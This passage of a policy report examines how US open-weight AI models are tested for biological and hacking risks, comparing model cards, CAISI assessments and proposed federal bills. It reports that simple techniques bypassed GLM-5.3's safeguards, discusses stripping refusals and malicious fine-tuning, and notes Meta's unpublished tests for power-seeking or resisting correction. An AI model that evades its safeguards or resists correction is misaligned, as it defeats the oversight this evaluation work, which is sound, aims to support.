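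Encouragingly, two governments produced a useful first estimate of hacking ability within a week of launch, without needing the weights. An American company could give CAISI at least as long to test a model by offering it through the company's own service before publishing the weights.

In its next assessment, on 17 September, CAISI rated Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) recount in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed. In their tests, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, an ability that Anthropic had first announced in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. An American developer who argues that releasing its model adds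 little to the existing danger would now have to compare the model with GLM-5.3, which makes the argument easier to make for hacking.

### The record on American open models

The only American open-weight model that clearly appears in CAISI's published tests is gpt-oss, which CAISI compared with DeepSeek the month after OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights. There is no public record that CAISI tested gpt-oss, or any other American open-weight model, before release. OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI, but did not name it among the outside reviewers of gpt-oss.

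NIST's list of CAISI announcements, which runs to late November 2026, includes assessments of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but none devoted to an American open model. The list is incomplete, since it omits the May 2026 agreements, which have their own page on NIST's site. Most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations are also confidential, so CAISI may have tested American open models privately.

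The lack of published assessments is only weak evidence that CAISI hasn't tested American open models, but it means that people deciding whether to use, fund or approve one can't look up a government assessment of it. If a developer says the government has checked its model, the value of that claim depends on which version CAISI tested, when, in which subjects, and whether the testers had removed the model's refusals.

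American and Chinese open models therefore don't undergo the same published tests. This is probably partly because the Action Plan specifically asks CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. American companies also share models with CAISI under agreements, and they would share less if it published everything it learned. That justifies withholding results on unreleased models, but not on models whose weights are already on Hugging Face. CAISI could download Meta's Muse Glimmer or Reflection AI's Beam and run the tests it ran on GLM-5.2.

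The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published this kind of result before. When it was still the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart released the results of a joint pre-deployment test of a model.

The gap matters for the argument about competition with China. CAISI can test, at least for hacking and refusals, how much risk American open models add and whether they are safer than Chinese ones, but it has published results only for the Chinese models. The easiest remedy would be to include the two or three best American open models in its next assessment of Chinese models.

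Until then, a releaser can do some of this testing itself. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public, so it can run its model on both and compare the scores with CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It should use CAISI's limits on attempts and text, because these can change the scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 draft guide, is meant to make such tests easier to reproduce. Only CAISI can run its hijacking and refusal tests, which it keeps private.

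### What a releaser gains and risks by volunteering

The main benefit of government testing is expertise. Few companies employ people who know what has stopped real weapons programmes, and fewer can discuss it in a classified setting. CAISI might find that a model helps with a step the company had thought harmless, or that a result that alarmed the company is less serious than it looked. A company that learns this before releasing the model can still change its plans.

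To get the most from the test, the releaser should give testers access to its maliciously fine-tuned version of the model as well as the one it plans to publish. CAISI's published assessments don't include this kind of fine-tuning, and the agency may not have the time or training data to do it well. Because the fine-tuned version is the most dangerous file the company owns, the company could keep it on its own servers and let the testers connect to it, except where the work has to be classified.

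Volunteering for a test also has drawbacks, so some companies may prefer not to ask for one. The test may delay the launch, and CAISI may never publish the result, so the company may get little public credit. A bad result also puts the company in an awkward position, because the government then knows about a danger that the company could otherwise have discovered, or ignored, in private.

CAISI itself can do little with a bad result. It can tell the developer, share the finding with other agencies and, once the weights are released, warn the people who defend networks. It has no power to delay a release, order changes or fine anyone, though some bills in Congress would create a regulator with those powers. Before he renamed the agency, Lutnick said of models that the government has checked, "And we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for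 AI Standards and Innovation*.

The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has more power than the testers and has already used export controls against Anthropic. An alarming finding by CAISI could reach the officials who made that decision. This gives a company with a dangerous model a reason to avoid CAISI, which is bad for everyone else, but it also gives a responsible company a reason to go to CAISI early. Officials are more likely to discuss a problem calmly if they learn of it two months before a launch than if they learn of it from the news the day before.

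Before testing, the company and CAISI could agree in writing on which result would make the company delay release and what CAISI may publish afterwards. This would supply the next step the Action Plan left out, without requiring a new law.

### A small agency under new management

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It has also lost staff. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CIO Dive had already noted in 2025 that proposed budget cuts and the departure of key people had raised concerns about NIST's capacity.

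The White House has meanwhile become more involved in running the agency. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, Reuters reported, citing The Information. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for the later plan to move three senior staff. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.

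Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being close to the president could bring the agency more influence and money. The critics have a specific reason to worry about tests of open-weight models, because Kratsios, one of the three officials who signed the plan to promote American open models, would now oversee the people whose results might count against one. He also has an interest in avoiding a disaster caused by a model his office had encouraged, which could push him to take such results seriously. Outsiders can't check which interest prevails unless CAISI publishes its results.

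The Associated Press also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The first claim is too broad, since the GLM-5.3 assessment came out in September and the draft on uplift in November. It is more accurate for American models, because all the recent public assessments are of Chinese ones.

CAISI also has a weak legal basis. Lutnick changed its name and duties by announcement, and a later secretary could presumably do the same. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A committee vote is an early step, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. But a statute would make the center harder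 to abolish or redirect.

### Compulsory testing and its costs

The simplest argument for compulsory testing is that only careful companies volunteer, so CAISI sees least of the models it most needs to test. President Trump asked leading AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will check compliance. The Associated Press contrasts this with cars, where the government runs its own crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison fits open-weight models even better than AI in general, except that developers can't recall released weights the way carmakers can recall cars.

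The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they picked. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently. This would also add testing capacity, since an agency with $10 million a year could not test every American release in depth. If Congress made CAISI's approval compulsory without funding more testers, developers would have to wait for approval.

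Industry groups prefer to keep testing voluntary. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told CIO Dive in 2025 that voluntary testing would promote innovation and protect national security, and urged the administration to work with Congress to give CAISI enough resources. Testing delays are most worrying for small developers. OpenAI and Google have staff who deal with officials all year, and they can earn money from other models during a delay. A start-up with one model may have no such staff or other income. An open model can also lose its lead within a few months, so a two-month wait might use up much of its useful life while Chinese developers keep releasing models.

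This is a good argument against a slow test for every model, but not for exempting small companies, since a dangerous model is just as useful to an attacker when a small company releases it. A quick screen would avoid most of the delay. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that CAISI can roughly estimate a model's hacking ability in a week, and CAISI could immediately clear for release any model that is clearly weaker than existing open ones. The government could also set itself a deadline, after which the developer may publish if it has heard nothing.

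Biological risks are harder to test for. Testing a model with written questions takes days, but a laboratory trial like the one in Cambridge takes months to prepare and run. Requiring a trial for every release would stop most small developers from publishing anything. A workable rule would require one only for the few models that do well on written biology tests after someone has removed their refusals, and the government would probably have to pay for these trials.

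## Comparing the safety documentation of American releasers

CAISI has published so little about American open models that anyone judging one has to rely mainly on what its releaser wrote. That may be a long preparedness report, a model card of a few pages, or a blog post that promises more later. *Beyond the Binary* found in February 2026 that safety practices differed greatly between developers. It also found no common standard among them for when or how to release an advanced model openly, so releasers largely choose what to report.

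### What to look for in a model card

A card can be long and candid and still leave out what matters here. In its gpt-oss card, OpenAI reports that the larger model answered 78% of the questions in one factual test wrongly. It also reports that both models were worse than o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these weaknesses, but they have almost nothing to do with weapons. Five questions get closer to the risk of a catastrophe:

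- Did the releaser test for dangerous abilities in both biology and hacking? Counting refusals is not enough, because attackers can remove them. A useful test measures whether the model's help is correct, is hard enough that strong models still fail parts of it, and includes scores from human experts.
- Did it test the model after hostile fine-tuning? Some releasers only remove the refusals, which is cheap and reveals what the model already knows. Training the model further on dangerous subjects also reveals what a skilled attacker could add.
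- Did outsiders review the work? An organisation that wrote some of the test questions has not necessarily checked the company's conclusion. Reviewers are most useful if they see the method early enough to change it and can publish their own account, as METR did for gpt-oss.
- Did the releaser state a threshold for not releasing? A rating such as "moderate risk" means little unless readers can find out what would have earned a worse one.
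- Did the evidence come out with the weights? Later evidence can still warn users, but by then nobody can use it to argue for a delay.

Few releasers fully answer the question about thresholds. OpenAI came close on one test, TroubleshootingBench, where it calls the experts' score of 36.4% an "indicative threshold" that readers can compare with gpt-oss's score. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it would have weighed a bad score on this test against good scores on others.

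### Six American releases

The table below applies the five questions to six releases. Where an entry is "unclear" or "none mentioned," the releaser may have done the work, but a reader can't assume so.

| Release | Document and date | Biology and cyber tests | Hostile fine-tuning | Outside review | Threshold for not releasing | When the evidence came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Model card and study, August 2025 | Both | Yes, in both subjects | Yes, of the method | "High" capability; most cut-off scores private | With the weights |
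| Code World Model (Meta) | Preparedness report, September 2025 | Both | No | None mentioned, though outsiders helped write tests | Above "moderate" risk, judged against other open models | With the weights |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Model card, July 2026 | Both | Refusals suppressed; further training unclear | Outside testing, extent unclear | No settled stopping rule | With the weights |
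| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Model card, August 2026 | Biology tested, cyber inferred | None mentioned | None mentioned | Above "moderate" risk | With the weights |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Announcement and model card, October 2026 | Meta says it covered the most severe risks | Unclear | Unclear | Meta says the model met its thresholds | Card with the weights, full report to follow |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | Technical report, November 2026 | Small trial with novices; cyber unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

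Google (Gemma), Nvidia (Nemotron), the nonprofit institute Ai2 (Olmo) and the start-up Arcee (Trinity) also publish open-weight models. The table omits them because the answers to most of the five questions are uncertain for them. The omission is not a judgement of how well these developers test their models.

### Meta's Code World Model report

Apart from OpenAI's, the most detailed of these documents covers Meta's Code World Model (CWM), a fairly small model with 32 billion parameters that specialises in writing and reasoning about software. Meta published the safety evidence, Song, Ney and colleagues' *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2025), on 24 September 2025, the same date as the paper introducing the model, *CWM* (2025). A later copy of the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 11 May 2026, which makes the evidence look almost eight months late. A company's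 own site is a more reliable source for when it published its tests.

Song and colleagues compared CWM with three models that anyone could already download: Alibaba's 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, and gpt-oss-120b. They reasoned that publishing CWM would add little risk if it was no better at dangerous tasks than these models, and they did not try to show that it was harmless.

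The researchers made a reasonable effort to get good performance from all four models. They let each model write up to 65,536 tokens per answer and used the settings its developer recommended. For the biology tests, they tried six sets of opening instructions with CWM and found that CWM did slightly better with none.

#### Hacking

In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge. On Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level puzzles, CWM and Qwen3-Coder each solved ten, gpt-oss solved eleven and Llama solved seven. Meta also wrote 12 private challenges in which the model had to turn a software flaw into a working attack. CWM solved one, and no model solved more than two.

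The last test used ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a website where people learn to break into computers. The testers told the models what kinds of flaw to look for and which steps to take. When a model failed a step, the testers gave it the answer and let it continue. None of the four models broke into any of the machines.

Meta's safety framework covers much harder tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help. The researchers acknowledge that they tested nothing like a real company network and gave the models only basic tools. These limits would be a serious weakness if CWM had scored well. But a model that can't break into a practice machine with this much help is very unlikely to break into a company network, so the low scores are fairly reassuring.

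Some models described in general terms how to solve a puzzle but did not solve it, possibly because of their safety training. The researchers admit that a fuller test would have used malicious fine-tuning to bring out what the models could do.

#### Biology

Meta's framework describes two kinds of biological or chemical catastrophe. In one, a model helps people of low or moderate skill make medium-impact biological or chemical weapons. In the other, it helps highly skilled people make high-impact biological weapons. The researchers looked for two abilities that could contribute to either: knowing the relevant biology, including practical knowledge that people seldom write down, and designing or correcting laboratory procedures.

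The evaluation used public tests, private tests from SecureBio, and two sets of questions that Meta had written with the Frontier Design Group and other outside experts. To avoid including dangerous instructions, the experts chose less harmful organisms with similar properties to dangerous ones. One set has 400 multiple-choice questions based on 60 complete procedures for growing and producing 15 of these stand-ins. The table below gives five of the results, in per cent.

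| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 22 |
| Work with human pathogens | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31 |
| Molecular biology | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 33 |
| Procedures for stand-in organisms | 43.6 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 50.3 | not given |
| Finding mistakes in procedures (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | not given |

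Song and colleagues concluded that CWM "consistently performs at or below the level" of similar open models, and that publishing it was therefore unlikely to increase the risk of either catastrophe. Meta rated the model's risk as moderate. It repeats the conclusion on CWM's download page and refers readers to the report for the evidence.

The scores mostly support the comparison. CWM came last on eight of the nine biology and chemistry scores that the report gives as numbers, and gpt-oss beat it on all nine. That pattern is much stronger evidence than any single score, because many of the individual differences are too small to mean much. On the virology test, for example, which had only 101 questions, the margins of error were six to eight points.

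The exception is BioLP-Bench, where CWM beat both Llama and Qwen3-Coder at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and its margin of error does not overlap with Qwen3-Coder's. "At or below" is therefore slightly too generous for a skill that OpenAI had treated as an important remaining obstacle for novices. The argument still works because an attacker could use gpt-oss instead, which was clearly better.

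CWM also came within two points of the human experts on all three SecureBio tests. Under a fixed limit on risk, Meta would have had to explain why it was safe to publish a model that answers questions about dangerous pathogens as well as an expert. It could have given good reasons, since answering questions is much easier than doing the work. But Meta's method only compared CWM's scores with those of other models, so it didn't require an explanation.

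The strongest support for Meta's release came from an American model in its baseline, gpt-oss, which OpenAI had published seven weeks earlier. OpenAI had justified that release partly on the grounds that Chinese models were already about as good at biology. A series of American releases can therefore move the baseline, as Chinese releases can.

#### What Meta left out

Song and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning because they assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a poor assumption for open weights, since attackers can share modified models. Their report cites a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov whose title describes removing Llama 3's safety training "in minutes".

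The omission probably mattered less than the reasoning behind it. CWM refused none of the questions on the multiple-choice and written biology tests, so training it not to refuse would hardly have changed its scores. Extra training in biology might have raised them by an unknown amount. But an attacker willing to do that training could have started with gpt-oss, which was better at biology and runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

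The evidence on chemistry is much thinner than on biology. It consists essentially of one multiple-choice test with 408 questions, although Meta's framework also covers chemical weapons. Meta also tested whether CWM sought power or resisted correction. It reported finding nothing concerning but did not publish the results because it considered the research too immature, so readers can't assess the finding.

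Meta said it intended to explore malicious fine-tuning in later evaluations of open models. Readers can check whether its next releases include this work.

### Muse Glimmer and a higher baseline

Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters, about the same as CWM, but it is a general model meant to carry out tasks on a personal computer. Its model card is available as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy posted by Unsloth, which makes tools for running open models. The card does not mention malicious fine-tuning.

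Meta writes in the card that Glimmer doesn't count as "Frontier AI" under its safety framework, because it is generally less capable than the closed model Muse Spark. The company assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence". For hacking, it inferred a rating of moderate or lower because Glimmer was broadly weaker than the first version of Muse Spark, which had received that rating. For biology and chemistry, it ran six tests and a private set of tasks on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers. It refers readers to the Muse Spark report, which has separate chapters on general scientific knowledge and on these obstacles.

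The inference about hacking is a sensible first estimate, but it doesn't account for fine-tuning. Anyone can fine-tune Glimmer, whereas nobody outside Meta could fine-tune the closed Muse Spark. A slightly weaker model that attackers can train may become more useful to them than a stronger one they can't. A few cheap hacking tests would have been better evidence, and Meta already had several from the CWM report.

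Glimmer's biology scores also show how much the comparison changed in eleven months. The table gives the percentage scores of each Meta model and of the best model in Meta's comparison at the time.

| Test | CWM, 2025 | Best comparison model, 2025 | Muse Glimmer, 2026 | Best comparison model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 48.0 |
| Work with human pathogens | 31.2 | 48.1 | 52.3 | 59.6 |
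| Molecular biology | 32.7 | 47.4 | 41.5 | 58.9 |
| General knowledge of hazardous biology | 78.1 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 89.1 |

In 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was the best comparison model on all four tests. It scored higher than Glimmer, so Meta could again conclude that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. But on the human pathogens test, Glimmer scored four points higher than the best open model in the CWM report. If Meta had kept the 2025 models as its baseline, it could not have said that Glimmer was at or below their level on that test.

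These comparisons are rough. CWM specialised in code, so it was probably unusually weak at biology for its size, and Meta may have run some tests differently in 2026. The margins of error in 2025 were as large as nine points. Still, one model of about 30 billion parameters matched the human experts on the pathogen test, the next beat them by 21 points, and both received the same rating.

The average scores also hide Glimmer's result on ProtocolQA, the test about faulty laboratory procedures. Glimmer scored 80.2%, just behind Kimi K3's 81.9% and well ahead of the two models of its own size. CWM had scored about 53%. Meta seems to have used the original multiple-choice version, which is easier than the one OpenAI gave gpt-oss, so the score doesn't mean that Glimmer can fix a failing experiment in a real lab. But Glimmer runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker who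 can't afford the hardware for a larger model could get almost the same result on this test as with Kimi K3.

Meta let at least one outsider use the model before its public release. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, mentions this access in *Muse Glimmer* (2026). The firm was measuring performance, though, and Meta names no outside safety reviewer in the card.

### Muse Spark Open

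Two months later Meta published a far more capable model, announcing the release on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It can run on two Apple desktop computers, so a user doesn't need a cloud company that might notice misuse. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) presents the release as a change of direction.

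The announcement has three short paragraphs on safety. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and said the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also said the model had met the release thresholds in Meta's framework. The detailed results are in the model card, and Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon".

The statement about thresholds could mean Meta found that the model lacks high-risk abilities, or that it has them but the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta's framework allows release in either case. Both can be acceptable for a closed model, but releasing an open model in the second case means relying on safeguards that attackers can try to remove.

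PyTorch, a software project that many developers use to train models, identifies Muse Spark Open as version 1.2 in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta said in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* that it could not rule out that the previous version, when tested without safeguards, reached the company's "high risk" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. Meta released version 1.1 as a closed model with several layers of protection. Unless version 1.2 was less dangerous, the same doubt applied to a model that anyone could download and modify.

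Meta may have resolved the doubt by removing dangerous material before training the open version, or by running better tests and finding that version 1.2 fell below the threshold. "Could not rule out" is also weaker than finding that version 1.1 had the abilities. But extra safety training alone would not resolve the doubt. Anyone assessing Muse Spark Open should look in the card or the full report for its scores without refusals, preferably after malicious fine-tuning.

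Meta could also have argued that Chinese models already posed the same risk, but its announcement doesn't. It described the model only as the most capable open one from the US, which allows for stronger Chinese ones, and CAISI had just rated GLM-5.3 the best open model at hacking. If Meta relied on this argument, readers would still need a separate comparison for biology.

### Thinking Machines and Reflection AI

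Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 (Thinking Machines, *Inkling Model Card*, 2026). It has 975 billion parameters, more than Muse Spark Open. The programmer Simon Willison, who follows new models closely, thought the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. He added that the separate document on training data was even shorter, with "almost nothing of interest in it" (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026).

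Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4*, the card for a compressed version of the model, is short but describes useful work. It reports that the company tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats and its practical help with them. The company also checked whether the model behaved as safely with sound and images as with text. The image check matters for biology because OpenAI had counted gpt-oss's inability to see images as a limit on its use in a laboratory.

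NVIDIA, which offers Inkling on its own site, adds that the tests included "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The developer therefore did at least the easier part of a worst-case test, but this doesn't show what Inkling could do after an attacker had trained it on dangerous subjects. NVIDIA also lists external testing but doesn't say who did it or whether the testers agreed with the developer's conclusions.

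Thinking Machines handled the smaller version more cautiously than many companies would. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was previewing Inkling-Small but would release its weights only after testing. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 30 July, just over two weeks later. Such a delay is a safeguard only if a bad test result could extend it. Thinking Machines says it chooses "the most open option the evidence supports", but it has not settled what evidence would rule an option out.

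Axios also reported that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.5. A model card should disclose such data, since training on it can pass on another model's knowledge and behavior without the developer intending it. Using Chinese models' output also makes it harder to treat American and Chinese open models as separate alternatives.

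Inkling falls well below the compute threshold in the state disclosure laws. Willison says it was trained on 45 trillion tokens. The usual estimate, counting only the 41 billion parameters active for each token, is 6 × (4.1 × 10¹⁰) × (4.5 × 10¹³), or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a ninth of the threshold. Later training would add to this, but probably not enough to reach the threshold. Developers can therefore release even a very large open model with whatever documentation they consider sufficient.

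Of these releasers, only Reflection AI measured how much an open model helped actual novices, in a trial described in its report on Beam. It was too small to settle much and is mainly useful as an example. If Reflection AI repeated the trial with a few hundred people and a group without AI, it would have better evidence about novices than OpenAI had for gpt-oss.

### Google, Nvidia, Ai2 and Arcee

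When Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said it had specifically tested the models for help in making harmful substances, because they were better at science than earlier ones, and had found a low risk. That result doesn't cover Gemma 4, but Meta tested the 31-billion-parameter version for comparison with Glimmer. Gemma 4 scored higher than Glimmer on four of the six biology and chemistry tests, including 43.5% on virology troubleshooting, about twice the average of human experts. If Google publishes scores on the same tests, readers can compare them with those from Meta, a competitor with no reason to favor Gemma.

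Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data as well as its weights, so outsiders can search the data for dangerous material. With most other developers, they have to trust a sentence or two about filtering. Ai2's release is excellent documentation of the training data, but it doesn't measure the model's capabilities.

James Zhang found that Nvidia's general safety policy does not describe an attacker, so readers of a Nemotron model card should check whether the card describes one. Arcee's Trinity Large has about 400 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest Olmo 3 model, so a missing safety test would be a bigger problem for Trinity than for Olmo.

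### What a missing test means

A model may be harmless even if its releaser publishes no worst-case test. How much a reader should worry depends mainly on whether there is better evidence about a stronger open model.

CWM was a fairly easy case. It was weaker than gpt-oss at biology, and OpenAI had already fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse and judged it to be below the company's High threshold. A reader could infer that CWM was probably below it too. This assumes that hostile training would not improve CWM much more than it improved gpt-oss, and that CWM is not much cheaper or easier for an attacker to use. Both assumptions are plausible but not certain. A small university laboratory releasing a model like CWM could reasonably run the public tests, remove the refusals, compare the results with those of a stronger model and stop there.

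The same reasoning works less well for Glimmer. It beat gpt-oss's 2025 score on the pathogen test, so OpenAI's result no longer covers it on every measure. Kimi K3 is stronger than Glimmer, but CAISI and AISI assessed its hacking without fine-tuning it for misuse, so their assessment doesn't show how dangerous it could become. Comparing the two models shows that an attacker has a better option than Glimmer, but not that either model is safe. Small size is also a poor guide by itself, since Glimmer has slightly fewer parameters than CWM.

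A model near the frontier may have no stronger open model to be compared with, and the closed models that match it may already be over the limit, so a missing test leaves almost the whole question open. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards makes more difference in larger models, so the models with the least relevant comparisons may also change most when their safeguards are removed.

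The absence of outside review also matters more for stronger models. A reader can catch most mistakes about a weak model by rerunning the public tests, but the important tests for a strong model are private or need experts, and the company has more money at stake in the results. Someone deciding whether to approve or fund the release of a strong model should ask for the missing results and treat the model as untested if the company can't provide them.

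### Whether documentation has kept up with capability

Companies now write more about their most capable models, but the evidence most relevant to open weights has not improved since OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. That release is still the only one in the table with a full test of malicious fine-tuning and a published review of the method. Every later release in the table except CWM came out in the second half of 2026, when open models were much stronger and there was more reason to run such a test.

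Meta's three releases are easier to compare because they came from one company within thirteen months. CWM had its own report on the day of release, with scores for every comparison model and a frank list of weaknesses. Glimmer had only a few paragraphs and one table of biology scores. The shorter documentation was partly justified because Meta could refer to its long report on Muse Spark, which did not exist in 2025. Glimmer scored 35 on Artificial Analysis' general scale in August 2026, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for the closed version of Muse Spark 1.2. Two months later, Meta published the weights for Muse Spark 1.2 with a model card and left the full evaluation report for later.

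Commercial pressure may explain some of this. A company that wants to release the best American open model before a competitor does has a reason not to wait for its report, and that reason doesn't apply to a research model like CWM. But Meta must already have finished the tests behind its decision to release Muse Spark Open, so publishing the full report with the weights would have delayed the release only by the time needed to write up the results.

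## Capability limits above which release would stop

Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met its release thresholds, but didn't say in its announcement what result would have kept the weights private. A capability limit defines that result before testing starts. It works only if someone can measure a model against it and someone has the power to stop a release. American developers set their own limits and measure their own models, and outsiders have little power to stop a release.

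### What developers promise

OpenAI published gpt-oss after finding it below "High", the capability level at which the company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI may still release a High model if it judges the safeguards good enough, but an open model's safeguards would have to survive hostile fine-tuning. This should rule out open release of most High models, though OpenAI has not promised to withhold them.

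The precedent has become more restrictive as OpenAI's models have improved. Even its cheapest GPT-5.6 model counts as High in both biology and hacking, so if the company still releases open weights only for models below High, its next open model must be weaker than that one in both areas.

Meta, which loosened its 2025 promise, and Thinking Machines have no firm limit on open release either.

These policies also leave a lot of room in how to measure a threshold. Gupta and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and found that most define a weapons threshold in roughly the same way. A model crosses it when it can teach non-experts as well as an expert would and its help reliably leads to a working weapon. But the companies differ substantially in how they test for this.

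In Amazon's version, participants counted as non-experts in biology if they had taken at least one college course in the life sciences but had not finished a degree in them, and the attack had to be capable of causing at least 100 casualties. A company that recruited people who had never studied biology, or counted smaller attacks, could get a different answer about the same model, so two developers that both promise not to publish a model giving "meaningful help to novices" may have promised quite different things.

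Enforcement is weak. California can fine some large developers for breaking their published frameworks, and outside auditors could check whether a company kept to its own limit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire such auditors. But if a company never promised to withhold anything, auditors would have no limit to check.

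### Three federal proposals

Three proposals from members of Congress would let the government block a dangerous model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a notice carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer.

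| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who checks the model | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly the developer | Licensed private verifiers, for the biggest companies | Emergency order from the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Private verifiers | Refuse the approval that every covered release needs |
| SAFE AI Act | The government, through safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary blocks the release |

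The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no separate rule for open weights in any of the three, so the question is how the general rules in each would apply to a developer about to publish weights.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), clearly covers open weights. It defines deploying a model in the same terms as California's law. It also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

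Under the second definition, a company that sells access to a model for six weeks and then publishes the weights could not rely on the assessment it wrote for the closed service.

There is an exception for giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which sensibly lets a company share weights with testers before launch. A developer might try to describe a public download as a research release, but that argument would be weak once ordinary businesses were using the model.

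The duties depend on size. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time of release. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

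The framework must identify risk thresholds, but the developer chooses them. The federal government would write minimum requirements for frameworks, which might narrow that choice. For the largest companies, a model's expected benefits must also outweigh its catastrophic risk. This general standard sets no fixed limit, so a more useful model may carry more risk. The text does not specify whether an advantage over China counts as a benefit. If it does, a verifier could accept more risk from an American open model because of competition, which a fixed limit is meant to prevent.

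The bill is also ambiguous about Chinese models, though Congress could fix this with a small change in wording. Help with a weapon counts towards catastrophic risk only if it "is not publicly available". A separate exclusion for public information, like California's, does not cover information available only from another AI model. A developer could argue that help anyone can get from a downloadable Chinese model is publicly available and so doesn't count, even though the separate exclusion would not cover it.

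Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding. A verifier that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately would be a crime.

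These orders would work on open weights only before publication, so officials would need to know about the release in advance. But the July bill lets a developer publish its risk report when it releases the model. The biggest companies would have a verifier watching them, though a start-up with a dangerous model might not.

According to the summary, section 8 is also the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department probably could not then repeat its June 2026 action against Anthropic on those grounds. That would give open-weight developers more legal certainty but remove a power that officials have already used.

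LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the July bill as pending in committee. Trahan's revision keeps the emergency power but drops the ban on stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision.

#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

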